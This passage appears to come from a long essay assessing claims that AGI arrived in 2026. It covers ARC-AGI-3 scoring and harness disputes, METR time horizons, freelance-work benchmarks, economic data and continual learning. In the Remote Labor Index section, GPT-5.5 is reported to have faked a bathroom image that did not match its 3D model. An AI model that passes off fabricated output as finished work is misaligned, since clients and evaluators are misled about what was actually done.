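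A system that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 therefore gets 1%, and one that needs twice the human number gets 25%. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more:

game score = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

In a game with five levels, the last level is worth a third of the total and the first a fifteenth. A game's score is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all games.

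A system could score 7.8% by finishing every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline, so the score is not the percentage of games solved. Another system could score nearly as much (6.7%, if every game had five levels) by playing the first level of each game at human speed and then getting stuck. Only the level-by-level results would distinguish these failures. Squaring also makes progress look more sudden, because a system that gradually cuts its actions from five times the baseline to the baseline rises from 4% to 100%.

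The statement that "humans can solve 100%" of ARC-AGI-3 means that each game was solved by some people. On the two earlier versions, average individuals scored 76% and 60%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The baseline for each ARC-AGI-3 level leaves out people who gave up on it, so a system that scores 100% matches the middle finisher, who is better than the average participant.

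The score counts only actions, so a system can think for any length of time between moves. The foundation calls its decision to combine time, computing and risk into one count of actions "opinionated". By that count, Astra learns these games as efficiently as people do, but it costs much more. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $20 for each game they finished. The price of running models tends to fall quickly, so the gap reflects how the score defines efficiency more than a lasting weakness in Astra.

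### The scores of 2026

The table gives results on the semi-private games. The standard harness is the foundation's minimal software. A provider adapter also uses the model company's features for preserving the model's work between moves.

| When | System | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
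| By early September | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Reported in December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Reported in December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Reported in December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

For some weeks after the March launch, newer models hardly improved on the first results. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%. Sol's score comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, and Opus 5's score comes from Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both of Astra's scores, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the December scores.

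### What each harness preserves

Under the standard harness, the model sees the grid and replies with an action. Its reply stays available on the next turn, so the model can leave itself notes. But the harness discards the private reasoning the model produces before each reply. In July the harness also deleted the earliest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. A person in the same position would forget why they had made each move as soon as they had made it, and would have only their notes to go on.

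OpenAI objected to this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game, so its low score on two-dimensional puzzles was surprising. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning from move to move and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, which is called compaction. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it produced a sixth as much text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

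The provider adapter does the same two things for Astra, and it raises the score more than any increase in reasoning effort does. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. Without the adapter, going from medium to maximum effort raised the score from 38.6% to 62.7% and cut the cost from $48,090 to $26,098, because Astra needed fewer moves.

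OpenAI was right that the standard harness understates what its models can do. The human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter, which lets the model do the same, gives the fairer comparison with people. It is also closer to how customers use the model.

A single neutral setup is better for comparing models with one another. It gives every company's model the same interface, and no company can gain by tuning its own software to the test. It also still separates the models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points on the standard harness, whereas with adapters GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are both so close to the maximum that their scores show little about which is better. But the standard harness now partly measures how well a model writes notes for itself, which is a useful ability but not the one in the benchmark's description.

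Other harnesses are built for these particular games. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan their moves. They report about 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95% with Sol. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that another harness raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 85.1%. These methods may be clever and even general, but anyone can study the public games while designing a harness. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

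In its early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another game. The model could evidently read the grids and control the game once it had the right strategy, but people had supplied that strategy. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), which describes a similar system, acknowledges that only tests on private games can show whether its tools are general.

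### A comparison that mixed two tests

Much of the coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra was tested with the adapter and Sol with the standard harness. Constantin admits that The Next Web, which published her correction, had made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

There are two fair comparisons. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. With the adapter, it rose from about 30% to 99.9%. The 30% is an OpenAI estimate that intenex, a Hacker News user, quoted from the launch material. Either is a very large gain for two months. Constantin's headline therefore overcorrects, since Sol used the same kind of software in July and scored far below Astra.

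OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch, according to Constantin. ARC Prize had planned an official leaderboard without harnesses, but it will now publish labelled scores both with and without them.

The launch scores need the same caution, because the 0.5% cited in March also depended on the harness and did not prove that AI could not learn new things.

### The rules Astra wrote for itself

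ARC Prize found that Astra built compact world models of unfamiliar games, written as logical rules in its own shorthand. In the game s5i5, one note began "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…", recording the level, the direction a central hub pointed and the lengths of the moving parts. Astra also listed what each control did. A player with rules like these can predict a move's result without making it, which would help explain why Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

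Gary Marcus, who has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), which he wrote on launch day and marked as very tentative. But he thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and nobody outside OpenAI knew. He expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

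ARC-AGI-3 can't settle this, because its games are unusually well suited to players that write down rules. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a correct rule stays correct. Each level also has a definite end, and the game waits while the player thinks. Astra has already struggled without that pause, when it let an egg burn in the simulated apartment.

A direct test of robustness could use the same games but make them less predictable. For example, a key might fail one time in ten, or a rule might change without warning halfway through a level. Both Astra and people would play the altered games. Marcus's doubt would be justified if Astra's score fell much further than people's scores, and hard to maintain if both fell by about the same amount.

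### High scores from engineering

The foundation's annual competition shows how far a system can get when people prepare it for the test. Entries must run offline on limited hardware. In the results announced on 4 December 2026, a team called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and nobody won the $700,000 grand prize. On ARC-AGI-2, Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on hidden puzzles, compared with a winning score of 24% a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports Chen's score.

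*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the strongest entries, which scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using a single graphics card for nine hours. The entry is built on an open model with 176 billion weights. To fit the model onto the card, Frieder removed parts of it, stored many of the remaining weights at very low precision, and then retrained it to recover what it had lost.

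The agent plays in short bursts of moves, with each burst meant to test a guess about the rules. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, which remain available when its context window fills up. Its weights don't change in response to the test games, though one submission switched after six hours to weights that Frieder had trained beforehand by reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices about design, computing and training, rather than to any single component.

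This score is higher than Astra's 62.7% but is weaker evidence of general intelligence. The foundation warns against what it calls domain-specific overfitting, where designers build their own knowledge of a type of test into the system that takes it. In Frieder's entry, a person decided that the agent should run small experiments and keep a list of rejected guesses. In the standard harness, Astra's prompt included little more than a statement that it was playing a game and should win.

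Faisal reports that an even smaller competition entry, a model with 76 million weights trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. A model that small can hardly be general in any ordinary sense, so a middling score on ARC-AGI-2 can't by itself be a sign of generality.

### Proof of AGI, or a moved goalpost

Astra's result is strong evidence that a commercial model can work out the rules and goal of a small game it hasn't seen before, and win in about as few moves as a capable human beginner. That is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only retrieve patterns from their training data. Some doubt remains because outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data, so they can't rule out training on similar games.

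The Hacker News user intenex argued that a near-perfect score on the most famous benchmark for AGI progress makes a system "effectively AGI". Forrester also cites the ARC-AGI-3 result in arguing that the first stage of AGI has arrived. But Forrester's description of that stage includes recognising gaps in one's own knowledge and carrying out related tasks over several days, while the median human attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes.

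ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but says it is not claiming the model is AGI. It points out that the games, unlike the real world, have a narrow format and fixed goals. It also defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill as efficiently as a human, and success at one family of games doesn't show that a model can learn other skills that efficiently.

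Critics find this too convenient, because a new test can always follow the last. A commenter in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that models would score highly on ARC-AGI-3, believers would call it proof, and Chollet would say that companies had gamed the test before releasing ARC-AGI-4. ARC Prize is building ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to release it in early 2027. But it celebrated Astra's score as a milestone rather than dismissing it as gaming.

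Whether a new test moves the goalposts depends on what people said about the old one before anyone passed it. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Chollet as writing, after o3's success on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, that the benchmark was "not an acid test for AGI". ARC Prize says it gave a similar warning when it launched ARC-AGI-3. Given these statements, replacing a beaten test with a harder one is ordinary measurement. But someone who treated low ARC scores as proof that AI was nowhere near general, and who now treats high scores as irrelevant, has moved the goalposts.

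Chollet had expected a frontier model to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it. It took six months, which he called "about 2x faster than I anticipated" in a post quoted in the thread that intenex started. He added that the speed of progress would surprise many people. Pixel Magazine reports that he also brought forward his forecast for AGI, but the quoted remarks are about the benchmark and give no date for AGI. The size of any update is uncertain because it depends on how heavily OpenAI targeted the games. The more it did, the more the early result reflects the company's priorities rather than the growth of general ability.

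The foundation will find ARC-AGI-4 harder to defend. According to Faisal, it targets an "invention gap" and will require new ideas. Untrained people could manage the puzzles in earlier versions, so a model's failure could show that it fell short of human level. If most people can't invent what ARC-AGI-4 requires, a model that fails it may still match humans across a wide range of tasks, and the series will have begun to test for something closer to superintelligence. The share of ordinary people who pass will therefore matter as much as the first AI scores.

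## Tests based on paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. Puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI-3 can't test whether a system meets that standard. Before OpenAI existed, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the share of human jobs that machines could do acceptably, and the AGI Society included his idea in its collection of proposed tests.

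### What the charter leaves open

To apply the charter's definition, an evaluator first has to choose which jobs to include and how much weight to give each one. Suppose an economy has 100 occupations, and an AI system outperforms people in 60 of them, mostly office jobs. Those 60 might account for 52% of all wages but only 35% of working hours. The system would outperform people at "most" work measured by number of occupations or by wages, but not by hours.

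Pay also changes in response to AI. If software translates contracts for a few cents, clients will pay human translators less, and translation will make up a smaller share of the economy's wages. A system's score based on current wages could therefore fall because the system had become good at translation. Evaluators can avoid this by using wages from a fixed earlier year, such as 2022.

"Highly autonomous" needs a limit on supervision, because an agent that an accountant has to correct twelve times is assisting her rather than replacing her. "Outperform" needs a limit on cost, because a system that uses $5,000 of computing to do a $600 job well is no threat to the person who does it now. The result also depends on whether the evaluator counts tasks or whole jobs. A system may beat bookkeepers at 90% of their tasks while their employers still need someone for the other 10%.

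### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids the question of weights by measuring how long a task takes a person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks. The length of a task is normally the geometric mean of the successful times, an average on which one very slow attempt has less effect. If there is no reliable time, METR uses an estimate.
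2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours and k = 1, the curve gives these probabilities:

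| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

The 80% horizon is two hours. With k = 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be eight hours, but the 80% horizon would be only 30 minutes, so the 50% figure alone doesn't show how long tasks can be before the success rate falls below 80%. The example also helps explain why METR does not publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result.

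An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon succeeds about 50% of the time on average across eight-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

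### How reliable the estimates are

In early 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model had nearly saturated the tests. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and the human times for many of the longest were estimated rather than measured. In May METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

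On 20 November 2026, METR released an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. According to Cotra, the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025.

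The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise them by 28–47%. METR also corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

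Doublings of the time horizon also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire, rather than an experienced team member, could do in two hours. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it.

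The November update included some tasks that require judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, the METR horizons that forecasters had inferred from models' other benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the inference rather than from METR's tests. Even if the whole gap is real, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if OpenAI's internal horizon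 doubled every 3.6 months, as the benchmark horizon does, it would trail by only about a year and a half. But Naam finds that it grew much more slowly than that between June and October.

### Freelance projects and office documents

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) contains 240 freelance projects that clients commissioned in 23 fields, including architecture, 3D design, video, audio and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of work and $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 per project.

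An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has up to 24 hours to produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results:

| System | Automation rate |
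|---|---|
| Best agent when the benchmark was released | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports a score of 16.1% for Fable 5. The difference is much smaller than the sampling error, about five percentage points either way with 240 projects. The rate rose about sixfold in less than a year. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, a quarter of the average human price. These scores date from the summer and do not include Astra. An AI as good as human freelancers would also score below 100%, since two equally good designers would not match each other on every project.

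Human graders are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge. It ranked the models almost correctly but scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human graders. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that did not match its 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and look at it, which current agents do badly.

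OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. Others in the same occupation compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a human's, without knowing which is which. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another, and OpenAI does not treat it as a full substitute for them.

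In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in about 71% of GDPval comparisons. The same model scored 2.5% on the RLI. Human experts judged both tests, so lenient grading by software cannot explain the difference. But GDPval tasks mostly involve writing documents, which a language model can do directly, while many RLI projects require operating design, video or audio software. Either score alone would badly mislead readers about how much paid work GPT-5.2 could do. OpenAI did not include a GDPval score in its launch announcement for Astra.

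Time horizons cannot measure performance on the RLI, because models are no less likely to succeed at projects that took people longer. Models still cannot transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, yet they can finish in minutes some coding projects that would take a person hours. Astra's horizon of about a working week therefore applies to software and similar tasks and cannot be assumed to extend to paid work in general.

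High scores would not be conclusive either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in the RLI and GDPval are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a system could do well on both and still be unable to take over a whole job. Low scores are more informative, because a system that fails when someone has already defined the task is unlikely to do better when it has to work out what the client needs.

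*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of them, including Astra's successor, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Tasks from one employer are a small sample, but the models tested are among the newest.

### Astra's scores on computer use and office work

OpenAI published scores for Astra on three benchmarks that resemble office work. It lists OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam under computer use, and AutomationBench under professional work. The table also includes a mathematics benchmark for comparison.

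| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 83.0% | 73.2% |

Astra's scores of 97.6% in mathematics and 41.4% on AutomationBench cannot be compared directly, because designers decide how hard each benchmark is and often choose tasks that current models fail. Without scores from people on the same tasks, nobody can tell whether 41.4% is far below what a competent office worker would score or close to it.

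Results also depend on the scoring rules. The OSWorld figure comes from a subset of tasks that work without internet access, and it includes partial credit. If an agent completed nine of the ten parts of every task, it would score 90% with partial credit and zero if only finished tasks counted. An employer who needs a correct invoice cares mostly about the share of tasks finished.

There is also a real difference in ability, because reinforcement learning favours mathematics and programming, where software can grade millions of attempts at a problem with a checkable answer. It is harder to reward a model for choosing the right tone for an unhappy customer or noticing that a manager's instructions contradict last month's. Even so, Astra's AutomationBench score was more than double Sol's from only about two months earlier, so a low score on a test like this can quickly become out of date.

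### The case that AGI is not a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people would learn little about the economy even from a perfect test of ability. In two 2025 essays, *AI as Normal Technology* and *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that a new ability has economic effects only after someone builds it into useful products and organisations change how they work. Those changes depend on training, law, trust and management, and happen only as fast as people and institutions adapt. They conclude that no level of ability, whatever it is called, will cause a sudden economic change, and that an announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments no particular reason to act.

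Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

The argument's weakest assumption is that people will always have to do the reorganising. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI system that met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter could do much of this work itself, including writing the connecting software, moving the records and training the staff. A company could also use the system like a remote worker, without changing much else. Regulators, customers and managers could still slow adoption, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, but competitors could build new firms around AI without waiting for old ones to change.

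The claim that no threshold exists has better support. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers gave over 60,000 evaluations of AI on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. AI's abilities mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. If this continues, any date given for when AI passed "most" work will depend heavily on the cutoff chosen.

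### The economic evidence of late 2026

People have taken up AI faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument might suggest. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But their argument depends on how deeply people use AI, and this figure includes even those who just ask a chatbot for a recipe. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on employment and productivity are small so far. They attribute the recent rise in productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI.

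Looking at the US economy in November, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). These figures measure spending, not what AI does for the people who use it, though people sometimes quote them as gains from AI. The figures would be just as large if the data centres produced nothing useful. Furman sees a small increase in productivity but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

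*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) suggests one reason. The study followed 718 firms and compared those that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more code updates for review. But the number of completed pieces of software work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the updates.

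Simple arithmetic predicts much of this. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time needed to produce software and becomes 30% faster, while everything else stays the same. The total time falls to about 91% of what it was (0.6 + 0.4/1.3 ≈ 0.91), so output rises by only 10%. Even if writing code took no time at all, output would rise by only 67%.

Slow code review may be due partly to AI's limited ability, and not only to slow adoption. If AI could check code as well as a senior engineer, firms could use it to clear the queue. If it can't, AI does not yet outperform people at an important part of software work, which counts against a claim that AGI has arrived. If it can but managers don't trust it to, the delay supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Chen and Stratton's data don't show which explanation is correct.

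Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in employment after firms adopted coding agents, and their data rule out an average fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. Yet companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That number could be too low, because it leaves out companies that did not give AI as the reason. It could also be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they made for other reasons, such as falling sales, to reassure investors.

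### Whether weak data can refute an arrival claim

Defenders of an arrival claim can reply that economic data lag behind what AI can do. A system meets the charter's definition if it *can* outperform people, even if no one uses it for paid work. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, about five months before Astra's release, so the data cannot reflect its effects. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argues that the gains will not appear until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building with it.

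Furman (2026) gives an example of such a lag in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*. He once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which has a staff of about 35, and he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did under him. If he is right, the ability already exists but won't show up in statistics until someone runs the council that way. His estimate is one expert's judgment rather than the result of a trial, and many of his former colleagues disagreed. Even by his estimate, the council would still need about ten people, partly because somebody has to decide what it should work on.

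The reply is correct that weak GDP figures cannot refute the claim that Astra is AGI, but whoever makes the claim still needs direct evidence of ability, such as blind comparisons with professionals across a wide range of jobs. This explanation for the weak figures also becomes less plausible with time, and it is least plausible where adoption is easiest. A client who needs a logo or a floor plan can switch from a freelancer to an AI system in an afternoon, without reorganising anything. If AI did better work than freelancers at a lower price, freelancers' rates and orders should fall within months, long before national productivity changed.

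Narayanan and Kapoor also can't use the weak data as evidence against a claim that AGI has arrived. If economic effects always come slowly, as their theory holds, the statistics for 2026 would look much the same whether or not a system had just met the charter's definition.

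## Abilities that critics say are missing

Economic statistics can't settle whether a system such as Astra is general, so many critics point to an ability that people have and current AI lacks. They conclude that AGI has not arrived, or that it is decades away.

### Continual learning

Musser reports that Goertzel faults current models for being unable to learn. Most employees are much better at a job after six months than on their first day, but a model with fixed weights does not improve like this on its own.

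Developers have a reason for fixing the weights. A neural network stores everything it knows in the same weights, so training it on something new can overwrite older knowledge. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces research on this problem, catastrophic forgetting, back to 1989. An agent can avoid it by storing what it learns in its harness, as notes, memory files or reusable skills. The paper writes both kinds of learning as one update:

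(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything the harness retains, e for new experience, and U for the procedure that turns experience into changes. In an agent with frozen weights, only s changes.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared agents that kept a record of their earlier work with the same agents starting afresh on every problem. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have deliberately cryptic names, and where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that works this out early should need fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong. The researchers measured

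gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40% without experience and 55% with it, out of a possible 100%, has made 15 of the 60 points of possible improvement, a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, had an average gain of 25.4% across six tasks. The same model gained only 18.2% when it had to keep notes instead. Agents often stuck to wrong early conclusions even after feedback. A gain of 100% is probably unattainable, because even a quick learner must use some queries to learn how the tables work. The models were older than Astra, and Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes the weights.

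The usual reply is that good notes can replace changes to a model's weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory received verdicts on its attempts, followed by corrections. One model, Mistral Large, then succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as it did with a fixed library of documents. The memory also enabled agents to solve 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that agents don't strictly need weight updates, but says they cannot yet improve reliably over long deployments. Memory and weight updates may work best together, since *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses its stored experience.

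*Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models on 120 tasks, each with five assignments in the same job. An agent had to pass each assignment to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. These figures look low partly because one failure locks every later assignment in the task. An agent that learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would do almost as well, passing about 46% of all assignments and completing about 24% of tasks. The assignments may also get harder, so the totals alone don't show how much the agent learned.

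Whether notes are enough depends on what an agent has to learn. An agent can easily record a client's preferences or the steps of a tax filing in a text file, but not the skill of hearing that a piano is slightly out of tune. A performance-based definition of AGI doesn't depend on where the knowledge is stored. But in the tests by Asawa and colleagues, a full history worked better than notes, and the full history of a year's work would not fit in a context window. This is a weakness of current agents that better note-taking or occasional retraining could reduce.

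### Learning from little data

Kenneth Forbus, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, compares data efficiency to fuel efficiency and defines it as the amount of data a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Bach makes the strongest objection on this point, arguing that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the whole internet.

Models are trained on far more language than a person encounters. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years, or roughly 300 million tokens. LeCun estimates that the public text on the internet amounts to about 30 trillion tokens, so a model trained on all of it would have processed about 100,000 times as much as that person.

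A developer pays for this training only once, however, and can then run any number of copies. The need for data matters most where the data doesn't exist, as with a rare disease or a newly invented machine. In those cases, the important measure is how many examples a trained model needs to learn something new. The best evidence on this is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, where Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. So Bach is right about how developers make these models, but a finished model can learn as efficiently as a person, at least in games like these.

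Bach's standard is also higher than human level, so failing it doesn't show that a system falls short of AGI.

### Reliability

A reliable agent succeeds consistently, copes with small changes in its instructions, and is confident only when it is likely to be right. An average success rate doesn't show much of this. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of a set of tasks. One always succeeds on the same 80% and always fails on the rest, so its owner can learn which tasks to give it. The other has an 80% chance of succeeding at any task. Given five attempts at each task, it will succeed at least once on almost all of them, but all five times on only about 33%.

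*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds that reliability has improved more slowly than ability. Larger models were generally more robust than smaller ones and better at estimating their chances of success, but often less consistent. Many models also gave different results when someone merely reworded the instructions.

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Astra's time horizon falls from 12 hours at 50% success to 70 minutes at 80%. The 12-hour figure may belong to another model, since it matches METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and is well below the working week later reported for Astra. The drop is still informative, because on the type of curve METR uses, these two figures imply a 95% horizon of only about five minutes.

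One reply to the critics, based on the same numbers, is that agents would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about a year after reaching 50%. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape, so that every horizon doubles together. The 80% horizon would then need about 3.4 doublings to grow from 70 minutes to 12 hours, which would take about a year at the recent pace of one every 3.6 months. By the same calculation, 99% success would take more than three years, although the curve is unreliable that far from the data.

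Checking for mistakes also makes an agent more likely to finish a long task. Keep the Future Human's *At the threshold*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, points out that a task with 20 steps succeeds only about half the time if each step is 97% reliable. If the agent catches nine out of ten of its mistakes and retries each of those steps once, its chance of completing the whole task rises from 54% to 93%. Checking works well for software, where tests reveal many errors, but badly for mistakes that nobody notices or nobody can undo.

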